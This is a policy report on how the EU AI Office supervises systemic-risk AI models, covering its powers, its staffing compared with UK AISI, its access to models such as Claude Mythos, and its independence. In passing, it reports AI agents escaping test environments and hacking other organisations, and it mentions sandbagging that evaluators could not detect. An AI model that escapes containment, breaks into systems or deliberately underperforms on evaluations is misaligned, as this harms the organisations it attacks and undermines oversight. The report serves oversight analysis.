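# Outside Assessments of How the European AI Office Oversees Systemic Risk from Advanced AI

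## What the AI Office can legally do, and where outside experts see gaps

The European AI Office supervises the companies that offer the most capable AI models in the European Union. It enforces the part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, that covers those models. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and not a separate regulator. The definitions on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page, part of an online edition of the Act, describe the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treat any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The Office's staff investigate, but the Commission decides on fines. Within the Office, the AI Safety Unit assesses systemic risks and evaluates the strongest models.

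The Act sorts models into two tiers. The lower tier covers every general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The provider is the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market. Its duties include documenting the model and publishing a summary of the training data. The upper tier covers systemic-risk models, which are capable enough that their failure or misuse could harm society at large. A model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is presumed to belong to this tier. Under Article 55, the provider of a systemic-risk model must also evaluate it, including by attacking it as an adversary would; assess and reduce the systemic risks; report serious incidents; and keep the model secure against intruders.

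Article 55 states all this in a few lines, and providers needed something more concrete. In July 2025, the Commission released the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that providers can sign to show that they meet the rules. According to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), some 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. Companies that refuse must still show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

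The providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the power to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. In between, the European Commission received documents and discussed providers' safety practices with them in what it calls technical compliance dialogues, but it could not compel anyone. Many of the outside assessments date from that year or earlier, so they judge the AI Office before it had enforcement powers.

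### From questions to recall

The mildest power is to request information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91* text, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation it must keep and anything else needed to judge whether it complies. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers. The Scientific Panel, a group of sixty independent experts, can also prompt a request and alert the Office to systemic risks. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the experts' appointment in June.

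The European Commission's *Article 92* text allows the Office to evaluate a model if the answers under Article 91 were not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a formal alert from the Panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit. It can then test the model itself or have outside experts do so, and the Commission can demand access through an API (an interface that lets software send queries to a model) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

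That phrase is loosely worded, but a set of procedural rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), now specifies what it covers. Access may extend to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the computers that host it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch how the regulator tests its model.

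Article 93 contains the strongest measures. Joel Christoph (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, reviewed them for the website Lawfare three months before they took effect, in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* He writes that the Commission can require a provider to comply, to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider can avoid these demands by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding, much as it does in competition cases.

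Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools but says companies can easily avoid it. He told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a company can say it has shut the model down and now uses a different one. This objection is serious when companies replace their models every few months.

Fines back all of these powers. The European Commission's *Article 101* text sets a single ceiling of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to infringing the Act, failing to answer a request for information or answering misleadingly, ignoring a required measure, and denying access to a model. Christoph gives the same ceiling for breaking the rules, but incorrectly gives a lower one of 1% or €7.5 million for ignoring a request for information or refusing access. The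 lower figure seems to come from Article 99, where, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, it covers misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems.

The maximum fine for refusing to cooperate is the same as for the infringement itself. If it were a third as large, a provider with something to hide could decide that refusing would cost less. Christoph estimates that the 3% maximum would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet. Before imposing any fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

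### Three early choices

Christoph looks to the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, for a precedent for how the Office would use these powers. The DSA's duties for the largest platforms applied from August 2023. Within months the Commission had opened formal proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases produced a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they still worked, because platforms that might have treated compliance as a formality saw the Commission asking specific questions and changed course. Christoph concedes that the comparison is weakened by the DSA team having more people and years of competition cases to draw on. Before August 2026, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, as Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe.

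Christoph then named three choices that would decide whether providers took the Office seriously. One was whether to send information requests at once, as routine supervision, or wait for something to go wrong. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers began, and says that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. This is close to what Christoph had recommended, but the requests followed several widely reported hacking incidents involving AI models, so they are not clear evidence that the Office is proactive.

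Outsiders can see very little of the second choice, whether to treat signatories of the Code visibly better than companies that refused. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories more trust and tells other companies to expect more requests, but it has not published the list of recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, explained that some providers got no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. That rewards talking to the regulator, not signing the Code. Meta's refusal has had no visible consequences so far, while OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies under the closest scrutiny, both signed. The only firm advantage of signing is in Article 101, which obliges the Commission to take Code commitments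 into account when it sets a fine.

The last choice was whether the Office would use the Act's structured dialogues to obtain binding commitments early. The European Commission described its technical compliance dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and said that it would, if anything, intensify them after August. Those talks are informal, whereas Christoph was referring to formal dialogues, which can end in commitments that the Commission can enforce. No such commitment is publicly known. Christoph warned that providers would take vague assurances as a sign that the Office wanted to avoid confrontation, and outsiders cannot tell whether the current talks produce vague assurances or firmer ones.

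### The rulebook for evaluations

The implementing regulation went through a public consultation in spring 2026. Risto Uuk (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, with *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. The response welcomed the broad access to models, the power to switch off logging and the power to order interim measures, which are urgent steps taken before an investigation ends. In its own response, CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association of computer, communications and internet companies, objected to all three provisions.

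Uuk argues for deep access by pointing to what outside testers have missed without it. METR, an independent evaluation group, tested OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 and noted that its set-up could not reliably detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can. The released version of a model may also have safeguards that block a dangerous task the underlying model could carry out, so an evaluator who sees only that version learns how good the safeguards are but little about the underlying capability. The final text of July 2026 adopts few of Uuk's seven recommendations.

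| What Uuk recommended in April 2026 | What the July 2026 regulation contains |
|---|---|
| Stricter independence for outside experts: no current ties to any provider, public declarations of interest, a 12-month bar on joining a provider afterwards | Partly adopted. Experts must declare their interests and stay independent during the appointment; no bar afterwards |
| Interim measures at any stage, explicitly covering models already on the market | Interim measures only before formal proceedings open |
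| Confidentiality for companies that complain about a provider | No explicit rule |
| Grounds, procedure and ceilings for periodic penalties, which mount up until a company complies | A mention of such penalties, with none of the three |
| Published summaries of evaluations, and a way for civil society to submit evidence | Neither |
| Evaluation periods that match the model's complexity and risk | No rule on length |
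| Access to the model both with and without its safeguards | Not explicit, though the broad wording on access probably reaches both |

The lack of protection for complainants may be a more serious gap than its place in the table suggests. A small company that builds its product on a provider's model is well placed to notice that something is wrong, but the provider can retaliate against a complaint by charging the company more or cutting off its access.

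CCIA Europe's sharpest objection is that the Commission has no legal basis for allowing interim measures against AI models. An implementing regulation cannot create powers that its parent law lacks, and the association reads the AI Act and the EU's market surveillance rules as allowing such measures only against AI systems, the finished products that contain the models. The Commission kept the provision, which applies only in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage and an initial review of the evidence suggests an infringement. If the association is right, a court could strike down the Office's fastest tool the first time a provider challenges it. Industry won some smaller concessions, including 21 days instead of 14 to answer preliminary findings (it had asked for at least four weeks) and a right to comment on the choice of experts.

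### Models and conduct that the rules may miss

This procedure does not apply to models outside the rules, and critics point to ESM3, a biology model that designs proteins, as an example. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, trained it with about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the number that creates the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission can still put a model below that threshold in the stricter class, but only if it is a GPAI model, which has to display "significant generality". ESM3 does one family of tasks very well, and in its 2025 guidelines the Commission looks for models that generate language, images or video. So a model whose danger, if it has any, lies entirely in biology may never be classed as a systemic-risk model, even though that class is meant to cover biological risk, and Articles 91 to 93 would not apply to it. A wider definition would close the gap, but it would also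 cover a great many harmless scientific tools.

AI agents raise a different problem because they combine a model with software that lets it carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The Act regulates models and systems separately, with the AI Office supervising models and national authorities supervising most systems. It is not obvious who is responsible for a risk that arises only from the combination, such as when a model is harmless in a chat window but dangerous once it can try passwords. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that took effect in July 2026, was meant to narrow this split. In the draft that Christoph described, the Office alone would supervise a system when the same company develops both the system and the GPAI model underneath. The Office would therefore supervise OpenAI's own agents but not those that another firm builds on OpenAI's models.

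Jimmy Farrell, who works on EU AI policy, points out that a systemic-risk model needs no approval before it goes on the market. The provider has to notify the Commission once it knows it is developing such a model, and it has to assess the risks, but it then decides for itself whether to release the model. The Commission's closest equivalent to a veto is interim measures, which can keep a model off the market. To use them, however, it needs evidence of an infringement, and it may never have tested the model.

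An approval requirement would shift that burden to the provider, but it would also make every major release wait for a small office to approve it. It would not address harm that a model causes before anyone proposes to release it, which is the kind of harm at issue in the first enforcement case.

### The first enforcement test

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said in October that the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

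The argument that the Office lacks authority over unreleased models starts from the definition of a GPAI model. As reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the definition excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. If an unreleased model is not a GPAI model, the Office's powers do not apply to it. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, holds that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) repeats his remark to Euronews that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service.

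The Commission has given two answers that are not quite consistent. In September it told Tech Policy Press, which published Soares's article, that a provider's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk run "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. On that view, an escape during testing is evidence that the provider carried out its duties badly, even if no one in Europe was harmed. In October an unnamed Commission official gave a narrower answer, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official said the Act becomes enforceable once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened when an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

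The narrower answer looks legally weaker. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as "product legislation", built around events such as placing a product on the market, and breaking into a company's servers is hard to describe as supplying it with a product. The lifecycle argument has a stronger basis, because both companies already have systemic-risk models on the market and owe continuing duties for them. Anyone making that argument must still explain why those duties extend to a different model that nobody has released. People familiar with the Commission's plans nevertheless seem to favour the lifecycle argument. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

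Pandit suggests using the Code of Practice instead, under which OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to reassess risks after serious incidents and to report cyber incidents. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI already failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier escape, in May. Using the Code does not fully avoid the dispute over whether the Act covers testing, because companies have a legal duty to report an accident in testing only if it does. If the Act does cover testing, the companies would gain little by arguing that the accident was unintended, because Article 101 allows fines for negligence. The dispute would then be about what each company had done to contain its agents.

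Timing may also be a problem. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, before the power to fine took effect, and its lawyers would presumably raise this in its defence. The Commission could reply that the duties themselves had applied for almost a year. Its legal position is stronger on the requests for information. Because both companies sell GPAI models in Europe, the Commission may ask for whatever it needs to judge their compliance, and a misleading answer given now is an offence in itself.

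Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Office has the legal powers but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. The Scientific Panel could strengthen the Office's position, since the Office can evaluate a systemic-risk model in response to a formal alert from the Panel. The European Commission convened a special meeting of the Panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. The experts raised the concern that many such incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny.

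Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. As of 6 December, neither had opened. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. By comparison, the Commission opened its DSA case against X in December 2023, four months after the DSA's duties for large platforms took effect, so an investigation opened this December would match that pace.

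## Whether the AI Office has the staff, expertise and access it needs

To investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI Office would need staff who can read a company's security records, rerun its tests and notice what it left out. Outsiders have complained for two years that the Office employs too few such people. They are probably right, but the figures they quote often measure different things.

### Counting the staff

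The law firm note *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*, from Soulier Avocats, describes a 2024 plan for an Office of more than 140 people in five units. The AI Safety Unit and the Regulation and Compliance Unit, which handles investigations and sanctions, matter most for enforcement. The other three work on robotics, innovation policy and the use of AI for social good, so the Office's total staff can grow without adding anyone who supervises a model.

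Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, gave an early count of the AI Office's staff in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), when he was arguing for more. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gave a new total in autumn 2025. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported the Commission's mid-2026 answer to a parliamentary question about staffing. Three press counts followed around the start of enforcement: Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, and a New York Times article summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

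| Date | Whole AI Office | Enforcement staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 working on the AI Act | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Not given | Transformer |
| Mid-2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 in the AI Safety Unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | Not given | 36 in the AI Safety Unit | Stan |
| End of July 2026 | Not given | 71 in the safety and compliance units together | Politis |
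| Late September 2026 | Not given | About 40 in the AI Safety Unit | New York Times, in Uuk |

Most of the disagreement arises because some figures cover the whole Office and others only the AI Safety Unit. The remaining difference, between 36 and "over 40" people in the unit, could be due to departures, unfilled posts or different ways of counting temporary staff. If 36 is right, the compliance unit has about 35 people. Voss's figure of 30 covers people working on the Act in any unit, so it is only roughly comparable with the July 2026 figure of 71, but enforcement staff seem to have at least doubled between the two counts.

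Reports differ on when the AI Office will next gain staff. On 31 July 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) described an additional 38 people who "will begin monitoring AI companies". Politis reported the same week that the Commission had advertised contract posts in the two enforcement units and expected about 40 positions to become available during 2027. These are probably the same posts. If they do not become available until 2027, few of the new staff will be there for the first investigations.

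The Office has also missed at least one of its own targets. In autumn 2025 it planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year, bringing its staff to about 160, but in mid-2026 the Commission still put the number at "more than 140". The Office had planned to reach that size in 2024, when it had less to do. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan for 53 more people to handle new work, including a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out products under supervision. Since the Digital Omnibus, the Office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Its staff must also read what arrives through the separate complaint channels it has opened for the public, for whistleblowers at AI companies and for businesses that build on other companies' models.

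### How many people would be enough

Voss wanted more than 200 people in the two enforcement units by the end of 2025. He based the number on the Commission's promise to expand its DSA enforcement team to 200. Seven months after his deadline, the two units had about a third of the staff he wanted.

Pour Demain, a think tank that works on AI policy, set a later and lower target. According to Christoph, its report found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise GPAI models by 2030. The Office had hoped to reach 160 staff in 2025, but that figure covered all its units. If the Commission fills all of the roughly 40 posts expected in 2027 and nobody leaves, the two enforcement units will have about 110 people, about 50 short of Pour Demain's minimum.

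Both targets come from people who want a bigger Office, and neither Voss's comparison with the DSA team nor Christoph's short account of the report shows how much work each employee would have. As a rough guide, the first information requests went to more than 30 companies, so the two units have about two people per company to study the replies, and the same people must also follow up incidents and prepare any formal case. By late September the New York Times was reporting that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement. Uuk notes that Voss told Politico around the same time that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Voss also blamed the Commission's working methods, which more staff alone would not change.

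### Why hiring is slow

Pay is the obvious obstacle to recruiting technical staff. The Office's 2025 job advertisements offered lightly taxed salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Transformer that the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said that the Commission has little room to offer more because its pay scales are rigid.

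The Commission hires only EU citizens and faces pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Baneth doubts that any written rule requires this balance and thinks it is more likely an unspoken political wish. Recruitment takes months, and Risto Uuk told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Technology specialists get contracts that come up for renewal every year and end after six years, according to *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026). Farrell, who works for Pour Demain, wants the Commission to move towards permanent posts.

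Even with better contracts, the Commission would be recruiting from a small pool. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that Europeans with the right skills often move to the United States for the money or settle in cities with more AI work, such as London and Paris, rather than Brussels. The Commission would have to remove several of these obstacles at once, because higher pay would not help it hire British or Canadian researchers whom the citizenship rule excludes, and dropping that rule would attract few people at current salaries.

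The Office has recruited some well-qualified people. Jan Brauner came to the AI Safety Unit from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The Office also hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, but at least two people left it for UK AISI in 2025.

Senior posts took longer to fill. In 2024, more than 100 days after the Office was set up, it had neither a head of the AI Safety Unit nor a Lead Scientific Adviser. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Petropoulos and Reddel urged the Commission to look for the adviser outside its own staff. They doubted that any EU institution already employed a highly qualified AI scientist. Their main argument was that the adviser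 would influence recruitment, and that good researchers would be reluctant to join an office without a respected scientist at the top. They added that if Commission rules made outside appointments impossible, the Office should perhaps confine itself to regulation and leave the promotion of European AI to a new research institution.

The Commission has now largely done what they asked, though slowly. Applications for the adviser post closed in December 2024, but it was still vacant in April 2026. By the end of July the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford. If Petropoulos and Reddel were right about the adviser's effect on recruitment, the Office lacked that help for its first two years, when it was hiring most of its staff.

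The Scientific Panel has also started work, and the Office can appoint some of the panel's experts to carry out evaluations. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026) describes the experts' job as advising and supporting the Office and any national authorities that ask for help. They bring knowledge that the Office could not easily hire, but because they are advisers, the Office's own staff still do the routine work of a case.

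### The British comparison

Critics of the Office usually cite UK AISI as the better model. It began in 2023 with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, a figure Transformer attributes to the Centre for Future Generations. In August 2025 it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical. By April 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The Office's AI Safety Unit has about 40 people in total, and the Commission says only that most have technical backgrounds.

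The difference is partly administrative. The British government pays technical experts at UK AISI double the normal civil service salary, Farrell explains, by counting the cost as research and development, which falls under capital spending. It also sped up recruitment through "class approvals", and it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, likened it to a startup inside government. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* goes further and calls for governments to hire AI experts at close to industry pay. That looks unrealistic for the Commission if industry pay means seven figures, whereas a European government has already doubled civil service salaries for technical experts.

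UK AISI had tested at least 16 models by April 2026, including three frontier models that had not yet launched. It relies entirely on companies' consent, since the UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The lack of such a law probably also simplifies the institute's work. Its researchers can spend their time studying models, while the AI Office has to write guidelines, check documents and prepare decisions that will hold up in court. Uuk told Transformer something similar, but still found it hard to understand why the Office was so much less ambitious.

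The United States also recruited quickly at first. Petropoulos and Reddel noted that the US AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, soon hired Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, to lead AI safety. Within the EU, France launched INESIA, an institute for AI evaluation and safety, in early 2025, and Spain's agency AESIA monitors whether companies deploy AI safely. These national bodies could share work with the AI Office but may also compete with it for the same few specialists.

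### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Anthropic instead gave access to twelve US technology companies and about 40 other, unnamed organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Within six days of the announcement, UK AISI published the results of its own tests. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, Farrell writes. It also succeeded at expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS. The institute could not say whether Mythos would defeat a well-defended system. Two days later, the British government wrote to business leaders about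 the risk and how to address it.

Nobody in the EU could do the same. Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's said it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos, though it had not tested the model. The Commission did not say whether the AI Office had access until 6 May. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a parliamentary committee that day that talks with Anthropic had not led to access. Sioli also mentioned "our analysis of the model", which must have relied on what Anthropic and outside testers had disclosed.

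The Decoder attributes the EU's exclusion to a lack of expertise. In the outlet's view, Anthropic was willing enough, since it had signed the Code of Practice and was already talking to the Office, but the EU had no counterpart that could work at the same technical level. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the Act, explained the exclusion to Politico in legal terms, saying that Anthropic had no binding duties for the model because the company had not put it on the EU market.

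Caroli explains why the Office could not insist on access, but not why Anthropic gave access to the UK, which could not insist either. The law was also less clear than she suggests. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that uses a model only internally can still count as having placed it on the market, for instance if the model is essential to a service it offers in the EU. Farrell argues that the Act applies from the start of training if the company plans to sell the model in Europe. The Commission said it was examining the legal implications, but it had no power to enforce either argument before August.

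American security policy may also have played a part. Glasswing's twelve core partners were all American, and the White House was reportedly seeking access for its own agencies. In June, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered both models offline worldwide, citing a claimed way around the safeguards. CEPS takes this as proof that Washington can cut off European access overnight. It is weaker evidence that Washington caused the AI Office's lack of access in April, because nothing public shows that it told Anthropic to keep the office out, and UK AISI had access despite also being a foreign government body.

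Of the three explanations, a lack of expertise best fits the contrast with Britain, but it is complicated by OpenAI's offer in May to give the Commission access to a new model with similar hacking abilities. (LaCasse describes an offer and continuing talks, although the article's headline is that OpenAI granted access.) The Commission had much the same staff as in April, so a shortage of experts evidently did not deter a company that wanted to cooperate. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to look more helpful than Anthropic, which had just declined to meet members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

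George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, said the aim was to help European institutions and utilities defend themselves. Anthropic had a similar purpose when it later offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which CEPS says had spent weeks asking to join Glasswing. Such access is useful, but the AI Office has to judge whether the developer has assessed the model's risks properly, and an agency does not learn that by using the model to find holes in its own software.

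Farrell concludes that Europe needs British expertise combined with the EU's legal powers. Politico had reported in April that officials inside the AI Office considered it understaffed and too low in the Commission's hierarchy to respond to a major crisis. Farrell therefore recommends a direct line from the Office's experts to Virkkunen and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen for when a new model is suddenly much more capable. The British prime minister already had an adviser who specialised in advanced AI.

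### Testing in-house

In May, the Commission promised to obtain access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers began. By early December, it had not publicly used its new right of access on either Anthropic or OpenAI.

CEPS argues that the existing law is mostly adequate and that the Office now needs to be able to evaluate a model's offensive cyber abilities itself rather than rely on the developer's claims. The case is strongest for open models, whose weights anyone can download, and which CEPS expects to trail the best closed models by about six months. The Office can test open models without anyone's permission if it has skilled staff and enough computing power. European governments would at least learn what to prepare for, though testing would not stop such a model from spreading. When Italy banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's app in January 2025, the weights remained available online.

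So far the Commission has sought much of this capacity from outside contractors. In July 2025 it launched a €9 million tender for technical support in assessing and monitoring systemic risks, according to Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels*. Hiring contractors avoids the EU's pay scales, and a specialised firm may already have the necessary tools. But the Office still needs people who can tell whether a contractor ran the right tests, and contractors may have conflicts of interest.

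Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the AI companies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, agrees that access is necessary but doubts that it is enough. Providers decide what counts as "safe", which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and the Act does not require them to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. This would make companies easier to compare but would not save the Office much work, because its staff would still have to judge whether, for example, two weeks of testing was long enough.

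## Whether the AI Office is independent enough

An AI Office with enough experts could still fail if political or industry pressure kept it from acting on their findings. The Commission's political leaders might hold back a case to protect a trade deal, or the companies the Office supervises might get the rules weakened before any case begins. These are separate problems, because a regulator free from political control can still depend on industry.

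### A regulator inside a political executive

Critics usually complain that the Commission has too many jobs. It drafts and evaluates EU laws, enforces the AI Act against mostly American companies, and negotiates trade with the American government. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, point out that EU law requires many national regulators to be independent, for example under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but does not require this of the Commission. They overstate this a little, since the EU Treaty forbids commissioners to take instructions from any government. But no comparable rule protects the AI Office's staff from the commissioners, who are also responsible for trade and industrial policy.

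Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, describe how closely the Office is tied to the rest of the Commission. The Office has no legal personality, so it cannot act in its own name. It is part of the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, whose management plan sets the Office's priorities and share of resources. The Act requires national authorities to have adequate staff and money but sets no such requirement for the Office.

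In 2023 the European Parliament's negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed an AI Office with its own legal personality, funding and staff, accountable to the Parliament and the Council. Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU's AI Rulebook* notes that conservative members had earlier resisted an AI agency because of the cost. The proposed Office would have been more independent than today's but weaker, since its main task was to support and coordinate other authorities.

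The evidence of political interference so far comes from the enforcement of other laws. According to Zenner and Koomen, the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after American tariff threats. Both cases were under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates competition on the largest platforms. Bertuzzi, in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, recalls media reports that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, lobbied to delay a sanction against Google. But the Commission does not always give way. Bertuzzi's article links to another Euronews story, about an €890 million fine on Google "despite looming new US tariffs".

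The US government has also put pressure on the Commission over AI. In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code of Practice (Euronews, 2025), but the Commission still released the Code that July. The Commission then sent information requests in August 2026 and has reportedly been preparing cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, so it does not seem to be driven mainly by fear of the US government.

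Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, published *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) five months before enforcement began. The paper acknowledges that there was no evidence of the Commission misapplying its digital laws, but adds that such evidence would be hard to find because outsiders rarely know enough to prove that the Commission should have opened a case. It also warns that "systemic risk" is still vague in practice, so a Commission under protectionist pressure could use the term to punish foreign competitors.

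### How a tariff threat works

Bruegel models the trade pressure as a game with two players. The EU decides whether to enforce its digital rules against an American company, and the United States decides whether to impose a tariff. Enforcement gives the EU a benefit B and costs the United States a loss L. A tariff starts a trade war, which costs the two sides D_EU and D_US. Bruegel assumes that B > L > 0 and that D_EU > B. It uses no numbers, but B = 3, L = 2, D_EU = 5 and D_US = 4 satisfy its assumptions and give these payoffs:

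| | US imposes a tariff | US imposes no tariff |
|---|---|---|
| **EU enforces** | EU −2, US −6 | EU 3, US −2 |
| **EU does not enforce** | EU −5, US −4 | EU 0, US 0 |

Without any threats, the EU enforces, because enforcing leaves it 3 better off whatever the United States does. The United States imposes no tariff, because a tariff would leave it 4 worse off whatever the EU does. The EU ends up with 3 and the United States with −2.

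Now suppose the United States credibly commits to imposing a tariff if, and only if, the EU enforces. The EU's payoff is then −2 if it enforces and 0 if it drops the case, so it drops the case. The United States gets 0 instead of −2, and because the threat is enough, there is no trade war.

If an independent agency decides, the Commission can no longer offer to drop the case, so the bottom row of the table disappears. The United States then gets −2 without a tariff and −6 with one, so carrying out the threat leaves it 4 worse off and gains it nothing. Bruegel therefore expects retaliation to become untenable over time, which would bring both sides back to the first outcome.

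The argument depends on the assumption that D_EU > B. If a trade war harmed the EU by 2 instead of 5, enforcing under a tariff would still be worth 1, and the Commission could ignore the threat without help from an agency. The argument does not depend on B > L, which only means that enforcement does more good than harm overall.

The model also works only if the American government is willing to hurt itself, because otherwise the Commission would not believe the threat. Bruegel thinks this is realistic and cites the 2025 tariffs on Canada and Mexico, which raised car prices in the United States. But the same willingness makes the last step less certain. A government that likes tariffs for domestic reasons, or wants to deter other countries from copying the EU, might keep them in place against an agency that cannot yield. The EU would then be stuck with a payoff of −2, worse than the 0 it gets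 by backing down.

The US government must also believe that European politicians cannot overrule the agency. Even then, a foreign government could demand that they change the law. In January 2026 the US State Department threatened Britain over an investigation of X by Ofcom, the communications regulator, although British ministers do not control Ofcom's investigations. Bruegel regards such threats as empty, which may be right, but Ofcom's independence did not prevent this one.

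Research on existing regulators gives the idea some support. Koop and Hanretty, whom Bruegel cites, studied competition authorities in 30 OECD countries and found that formally independent ones had a better reputation for the quality of their work. Ma also found that independence benefited merger and antitrust enforcement, but not where it existed only on paper and governments kept some control.

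### Why Bruegel would wait

About five months before the brief, Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025) argued that political pressure justified taking digital enforcement, including that of the AI Act, away from the Commission despite any drawbacks. By March 2026, Bruegel recommended an independent agency only for the DSA, where it considers the political pressure greatest and the rules settled.

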